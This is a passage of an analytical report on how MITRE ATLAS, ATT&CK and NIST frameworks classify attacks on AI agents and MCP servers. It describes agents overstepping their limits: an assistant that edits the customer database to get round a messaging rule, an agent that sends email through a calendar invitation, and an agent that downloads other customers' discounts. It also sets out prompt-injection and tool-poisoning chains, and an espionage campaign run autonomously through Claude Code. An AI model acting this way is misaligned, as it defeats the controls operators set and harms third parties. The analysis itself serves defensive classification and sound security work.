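Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July specification as the fifth, so a new version has appeared about every five months since November 2024. An entry called "theft of MCP session identifiers" would have been accurate in June, but by August it would have applied only to older servers. A catalogue that describes protocol features therefore needs to state which versions each entry applies to.

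Entries that describe the attacker's method last longer. An entry for "using an identifier that stands for someone else's work" covers both the stolen session and the stolen handle, and would have needed only a new example in July. The deprecation policy also helps, since cataloguers now have a year's notice before a feature is removed.

Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that the revision moved security decisions from the protocol to the people who build and run servers. This is correct for state, because each developer now has to design protection for handles and requestState. Anthropic had always left the security of local commands to developers, so the revision changed nothing there. A company that asks a supplier only whether its product complies with MCP will learn very little about whether the supplier signs its state blocks.

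### Where to record a flaw in a protocol

Operators can act immediately on an entry in a vulnerability database. Its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw, refers to a particular product and usually to the versions that need updating, and scanners can search for it. The STDIO problem fits this system badly because it affects many products. The Hacker News (2026) lists 15 CVE numbers for the same core issue, five of them from earlier, independent reports, and marks only three of those reported by OX as patched. Someone who read the 15 records separately would conclude that a series of developers had been careless, and might miss the design their products shared. The flaws in the abandoned servers have no CVE numbers.

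The Model Context Protocol's own guidance reaches the developers who can prevent further cases, and its maintainers can revise it along with the specification. It is also the only suitable place to document a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, such as an unsigned state block. But the maintainers decide what counts as a flaw, and their security policy lists intentional behaviours that are "not eligible as vulnerabilities". The list saves time on mistaken reports, but it also lets the designers of a risky feature rule on complaints about it. An operator who buys a finished product may also never read guidance written for programmers.

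A threat matrix is useful to that operator because it describes what an attacker does, regardless of the product. In the Windsurf attack, a web page led to an edited configuration file and then to a command running on the victim's machine. A defender who knows this sequence can monitor for agents editing such files, and Hirschberg's examples suggest that the same monitoring would cover Jupyter and other tools unrelated to MCP. The matrix does not show whether the installed version of Windsurf is vulnerable. For now, ATLAS's evidence requirement would also exclude most of the predictions about the July version of MCP.

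The STDIO flaw belongs in all three records because different people use each one: a CVE for each product that lets strangers write the command, a technique for the agent that rewrites its own configuration, and a rule for developers about which commands to accept. The records would be more useful if they linked to each other. An officer who found the Windsurf CVE could then follow the link to the technique and check whether the company's other agents can also edit their own configuration files.

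## What the frameworks cover and omit at the end of 2026

Security teams usually record ordinary intrusions in ATT&CK, MITRE's older matrix, and for years they could leave AI threats to ATLAS. That became harder once attackers began to run AI agents against ordinary networks. In October 2026 MITRE added AI techniques to ATT&CK. At the time, NIST was working on both attacks against agents and harm that agents cause without an attacker.

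### What ATT&CK struggled to express

Anthropic tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude, extracted the attackers' methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

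Guru and colleagues argue that the worst attackers were dangerous because of how they combined techniques, and that ATT&CK did not capture this, even though every observation fitted an existing entry.

The researchers' main example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group ran Claude Code on a machine set up for penetration testing, with open-source attack tools connected as MCP servers. The agent ran the commands itself, decided what to do next and chose which data to collect. It broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques under 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, but several accounts that the researchers rated low risk used more than 30, so an analyst who saw only the lists of techniques could not have picked out GTG-1002.

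Guru and colleagues name three behaviours that had no ATT&CK ID: running a whole attack autonomously, changing course in real time, and carrying out steps at an AI's direction with no person involved. They want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" that describe a chain of techniques rather than a single one.

Part of their evidence depends on a risk score they designed, which runs from 0 to 100 and adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An attacker who hands an entire operation to an agent will tend to score highly because the model's contribution counts towards the total. The weak correlation they report between the score and the number of techniques (0.27) is therefore less surprising than it looks. Their central point does not depend on the score, since a list of techniques does not record who or what chose the next step, or how quickly.

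The sample is also limited to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

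This gap differs from the ones that matter for the sales company's assistant. GTG-1002's victims did not need to have any AI, and MCP worked normally for the attackers. The nearest ATLAS technique, Deploy AI Agent, covers an attacker who launches an agent in the victim's environment, but GTG-1002 seems to have run its agent from outside.

### What version 20 added

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its release notes list "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions to Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the release, gives prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents as examples. Prompt injection is an attack on an AI system. Data removal could involve either a victim's agent that an attacker has misled or the attacker's own agent, and a defender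 would look for those in different places.

ATT&CK had AI entries before these. MITRE had released version 19 on 28 April, and a comparison of versions 18 and 19 by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research partnership with industry, includes a technique for attackers who query public AI services.

Version 20 does not seem to add the cross-cutting categories that were requested. Enterprise now has 15 tactics, one more than in the version that Guru and colleagues used, but only because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April. The October notes list no new type of record that would span several techniques. The closest existing type is the campaign, which groups the techniques used in one operation, and MITRE added one for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An analyst can explain in a campaign record how an agent chose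 its steps, but a colleague who searches by technique number may never see the explanation.

In version 20 of ATT&CK Enterprise, MITRE made minor corrections to existing mitigations but added no new ones. It did add detection strategies and analytics, which describe how to recognise a technique in a system's records. ATT&CK may therefore help a company notice a prompt injection more than prevent one. ATLAS is stronger on prevention than detection, with defences such as human approval but no counterpart to ATT&CK's detection strategies.

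### One attack in two matrices

Before October, the ATT&CK and ATLAS matrices had fairly distinct scopes. ATT&CK held methods that work against any computer. ATLAS repeated the ones that matter for AI systems, with a reference to the original, and added those that depend on a model. In the July 2026 ATLAS file, MITRE gives ATT&CK references for stealing session cookies, dumping passwords from an operating system and escaping a sandbox, but none for tool poisoning or context poisoning. ATT&CK now has its own entry for prompt injection, so both matrices cover the most important attack on agents.

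ATT&CK and ATLAS still require different evidence. ATT&CK records what attackers have done in practice, while ATLAS also includes attacks known only from research. MITRE grades hostile tool responses as Feasible, the lowest grade in ATLAS, so ATT&CK would normally not include that attack until a real case occurred.

The stranger's email to the office assistant shows what each matrix offers. If the assistant processes new mail automatically, an analyst using the July release of ATLAS could record the attack in four steps:

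1. The email reaches the mailbox (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application).
2. Its arrival starts the assistant, and the model follows the instructions (LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered).
3. The assistant queries the customer database (Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools).
4. The assistant sends the customer list to the stranger (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation).

MITRE's *Triggered* describes the second of these techniques as one that attackers often use against agents. At the end of 2024, ATLAS covered the arrival of the instructions well and the rest only loosely. An analyst using ATT&CK version 20 can classify the entry as prompt injection and can probably classify the last step under the new data theft technique. That may be enough for an investigator to send the case to the right people, but a tester needs the detail in ATLAS.

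MITRE refined some of that detail in July by separating hostile text according to where it comes from:

- Text from a website that the attacker controls may count as Drive-by Compromise.
- Text that enters through email or a service desk may count as Prompt Infiltration.
- Text planted in a database or document store that a tool reads is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.
- Text that a malicious tool returns on purpose is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response.

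The model might receive the same sentence in all four cases, but the officer would have to fix something different in each.

MITRE has not fully updated other parts of ATLAS for agents. It last revised 14 of the 16 tactic descriptions before September 2025, when it added its main batch of agent techniques. Only the Lateral Movement description mentions agents. The Exfiltration description gives the attacker's target as "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", which fits the theft of a model better than the theft of a customer list.

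MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to, such as "Agentic AI" or "Enterprise", but these tags can also mislead. Escape to Host and the use of stolen access tokens are tagged only "Enterprise", although both are relevant to agents. An officer who selected only the techniques tagged "Agentic AI" would miss them.

MITRE may bring the two matrices closer together in practice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) plans to add its scripts that re-enact attacks on AI systems to Caldera, MITRE's software for rehearsing intrusions. A team could then practise stealing a password and hijacking an agent in one exercise.

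### NIST's draft on attacks against agents

NIST (2026) published a draft of SP 2400-102, the successor to its AI 100-2 taxonomy of attacks, on 9 November. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier documents used "AI", as do NIST's other documents from autumn 2026. The office assistant remains in scope under the new name, because NIST's October definition of an SI agent is close to the definition of an agent system in its January request for comments.

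The 2025 edition had only two paragraphs on agent security. NIST describes the new edition as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems and corresponding mitigations". Vassilev and colleagues still classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur.

The main new feature is an index of attacks on agentic systems, alongside a general index of attacks. Vassilev had presented the general index as new in the 2025 edition, and expected it to let people refer to individual attacks and to help companies build products that check compliance. An index for agents could do the same for the sales company. A customer's contract might require tests against particular numbered attacks, whereas the AI RMF's Measure 2.7 requires only that somebody evaluate security and document the results. The agent index could also reduce confusion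 between the terms "agent hijacking", "indirect prompt injection" and "Agent Goal Hijack".

Neither NIST's bulletin nor the draft's abstract lists the attacks in the new index or mentions MCP or any other connector protocol. Both are short summaries, so these omissions are not evidence of a gap in the draft. The draft's scope matters more. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues covered only attacks that exploit machine learning itself, which excluded the consent flaw in OAuth proxies. If they have kept that scope, even a long list of attacks on agents could omit many protocol failures. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and NIST can change the text afterwards.

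### Harm that nobody instructed

Suppose the sales company's messaging server accepts only addresses already in the customer database. A salesperson asks the assistant to send a quotation to a new customer before noon, and the server rejects the address. The assistant has permission to update customer records, so it adds the address to the database and sends the quotation. Nobody planted an instruction, every tool worked properly and the customer received the right price. But the assistant bypassed the rule that would have stopped the stranger's attack.

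In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named such events "SI control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The paper defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and those actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge.

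The assistant's workaround clearly meets the last two conditions, but whether one quotation is "significant" is debatable. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores in advance, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. They also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. An officer could log the workaround as a near-miss and block it before the assistant used it for something worse.

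In a footnote, the agencies distinguish control incidents from attacks. If an agent acts on a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, they treat its actions as instructed. The stranger's theft of the customer list is therefore not a control incident, even though the sales company never wanted the list taken.

That distinction is clear on paper but may be hard to draw in an investigation. After memory poisoning, an officer who sees no malicious instruction in the last session might blame the assistant for something an attacker caused. Staff could also make the opposite mistake and search for an intruder who does not exist. In both cases, the officer needs a record of everything the model had read, including where its saved notes came from.

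The definition settles some of the examples Anthropic sent NIST in March. An agent without email access that sends a message by editing a calendar invitation has bypassed a control, so the case qualifies if the act was significant. The agent that works out salaries from budgets and offer letters is a less clear case because it opened no forbidden file. It probably qualifies too, since the definition includes "implicit" policies and the company plainly meant to keep salaries from it. The agent that deletes more emails than its user intended does not qualify if the user's instruction, as worded, covered the extra emails too.

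The agencies also quote NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident in full, which weakens Anthropic's complaint about it. One part requires harm "without lawful authority", which fits an authorised agent badly. The other covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, whoever commits them, so a written-rule violation by an agent could already have counted as an incident. The new definition adds unwritten rules and identifies the agent as the source of the incident, whereas the older one focuses on the affected system or information.

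The new definition still does not cover ordinary mistakes. When the quotation workflow priced a £140 part at £17.50, no agent evaded a control, although the error could cost the company more than the assistant's workaround.

### Why a threat matrix has no place for it

ATLAS organises attacks by the attacker's goal. Each of its 16 tactic descriptions begins with "The adversary" and gives a goal, such as gaining access, staying hidden or stealing something. None of these goals fits what the assistant did when it added the new customer to the database. It already had access and was trying to finish a job that a salesperson had given it. An analyst could label the database update AI Agent Tool Invocation, but would then have to choose a tactic and so invent a motive. MITRE's highest grade of evidence raises the same difficulty because it requires use by an actual threat actor.

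A company could treat the agent as the adversary and use ATT&CK's descriptions of account discovery or credential theft to decide what to monitor. This has some merit because an agent that looks for passwords leaves the same traces whether or not somebody told it to. The October practices come close to this view in advising operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

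Responding to an agent's uninstructed action differs from responding to an attack. The operator has no outside server to block or stolen account to close. It has to change the agent's task, permissions or model, and a catalogue of attackers' methods is little help in choosing among them. Filing uninstructed actions as attacks would also make the records less useful for estimating what real attackers do.

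Some ATLAS defences work against both. Human approval and narrow permissions could have stopped the workaround, and MITRE's mitigation on model alignment recommends training agents whose actions "remain in scope of the designated task". But ATLAS has no entry for the problem these defences partly address, so an officer who looks up defences by threat will not find them.

The October document sets out ten voluntary practices, ranging from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. Several would apply directly to the office assistant: giving it only the access its tasks need, stating the limits of each task in its instructions, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and having a fast way to stop it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices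 may apply to companies that deploy such agents, so the sales company has to decide whether it is one of them.

NIST plans more general guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants considered harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. It also lists future work, including an update of SP 800-61, the incident guide whose definition Anthropic and Microsoft had criticised.

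### People outside the company

An agent can also harm people who have no connection with its operator. Suppose an operator asks a purchasing agent only for a price, and the agent cannot find it on the sales company's website. The agent tries other addresses on the same server, finds an unprotected one and downloads every customer's discount. This is a control incident for the operator and a data breach for the sales company.

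Parnes (2026) criticises the October practices on behalf of companies in that position and calls victims "dangerously exposed" in a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

Under the practices, operators should set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. The ten practices also include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. All of these steps are voluntary and fall to the operator.

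The sales company would have to work out that an agent had made the requests, identify its operator and hope that the operator had set up a reporting channel. The company's server log might show only valid web requests. The criticism is therefore fair if it means that the practices give victims little they can do for themselves. NIST's plans do not obviously fill this gap, because NIST intends to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and the sales company is none of these in relation to the customer's agent. Giving agents separate identities, as the OpenID Foundation proposed, would at least help a victim find the operator.

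### Coverage in December 2026

The table below uses the July 2026 release of ATLAS, ATT&CK version 20 (October 2026), the AI RMF (January 2023) with its Generative AI Profile (July 2024), and NIST's November 2026 draft. "At least" marks an ATT&CK entry that applies to part of the attack, but version 20 may contain a closer match. "Undetermined" means there is no basis yet for claiming either coverage or a gap.

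| Threat | ATLAS | ATT&CK v20 | AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile | Draft SP 2400-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions; no defence attached | At least prompt injection | Too general | Undetermined |
| Tool changed after approval | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | At least supply chain compromise | Too general | Undetermined |
| Interference between servers | Same entry as poisoned descriptions, as "tool shadowing"; no defence attached | At least prompt injection | Too general | Undetermined |
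| Confused deputy through access tokens | Application Access Token, for use of the token; the consent flaw is outside its purpose | At least Application Access Token | Too general | Undetermined |
| Malicious registry package | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | At least supply chain compromise | Broadly covered, without detail | Undetermined |
| Memory poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | At least prompt injection | Too general | Undetermined |
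| Impersonation between agents | Entry too general | At least prompt injection, if the forged task arrives from outside | Too general | Undetermined |
| Failures that spread between agents | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, for planted data; accidents are outside its purpose | Accidents are outside its purpose | Covered in general terms | Accidents are outside its purpose |
| Altered protocol state | Entry too general | At least exploitation of a public-facing application | Too general | Undetermined |
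| Uninstructed harm | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose | Covered in general terms | Outside its purpose |

MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so the ATLAS column may soon be out of date. The last two "outside its purpose" entries for the draft are there because NIST describes the draft as a taxonomy of attacks.

### Cells open to dispute

The confused deputy is the hardest threat to classify. The attack on an OAuth proxy ends with the attacker using a token to read customer records, and ATLAS has had a technique for the use of stolen access tokens since October 2025, so one could reasonably call the threat covered. But an officer who read the ATLAS entry would protect stored tokens and might not fix the flaw in the proxy's consent process.

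MITRE wrote the rug pull entry mainly for packages whose publisher pushes a malicious update. The currency converter's remote server can attack without an update by sending a harmless description to the officer who approves the tool and a hostile one to the salesperson who uses it. MITRE's July text on tool poisoning includes remotely hosted services, so the two entries together cover this case. A reader who consulted only the rug pull entry might check version numbers, which this attack does not change.

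For registry packages, coverage depends on what the malicious code does. MITRE counts postmark-mcp as tool poisoning because the tool secretly did something other than its stated job. If a package merely uses an agent tool to deliver ordinary malware, MITRE suggests treating it as a malicious package or a supply chain compromise. This distinction is sensible, but it can put two packages from the same registry under different techniques.

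The impersonation row is marked "too general" because of two techniques, Impersonation and Masquerading, which Nguyen and colleagues read generously as covering agents. None of the techniques that MITRE numbered between March and July 2026 covers a task forged to look as if a coordinator sent it, or authority passed from one agent to another.

In the row on spreading failures, ATLAS covers how bad data gets in. Since July, the entry on tool data poisoning has explicitly included "false or misleading information", so a planted price qualifies even if it contains no instructions. ATLAS has no separate entry for how the price then passes from the researcher agent to the analyst and writer agents. MITRE could add one for attackers who target the agent whose errors spread furthest.

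Altered protocol state is a smaller gap. If an attacker changes a requestState block and the server accepts it and deletes another customer's files, the attacker has exploited a flaw in an internet-facing program, which both matrices cover in general terms. That general entry would not lead a tester to change the block and send it back. MITRE would have grounds for a more specific entry if someone demonstrated the attack on a working server.

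In the AI RMF column, "too general" means that the text gives an officer too little to act on. That would be a poor reason to rewrite the framework as a list of threats. The framework's breadth helps most in the two cells marked "covered in general terms".

In early December 2026, the core text of the AI RMF still appeared to be version 1.0, which NIST wrote before MCP existed. The evidence is indirect. NIST's two November bulletins announce work on an attack taxonomy and on incident guidance, and neither mentions a new version of the framework. In March, TechNet was still asking NIST to define agents in current and future versions.
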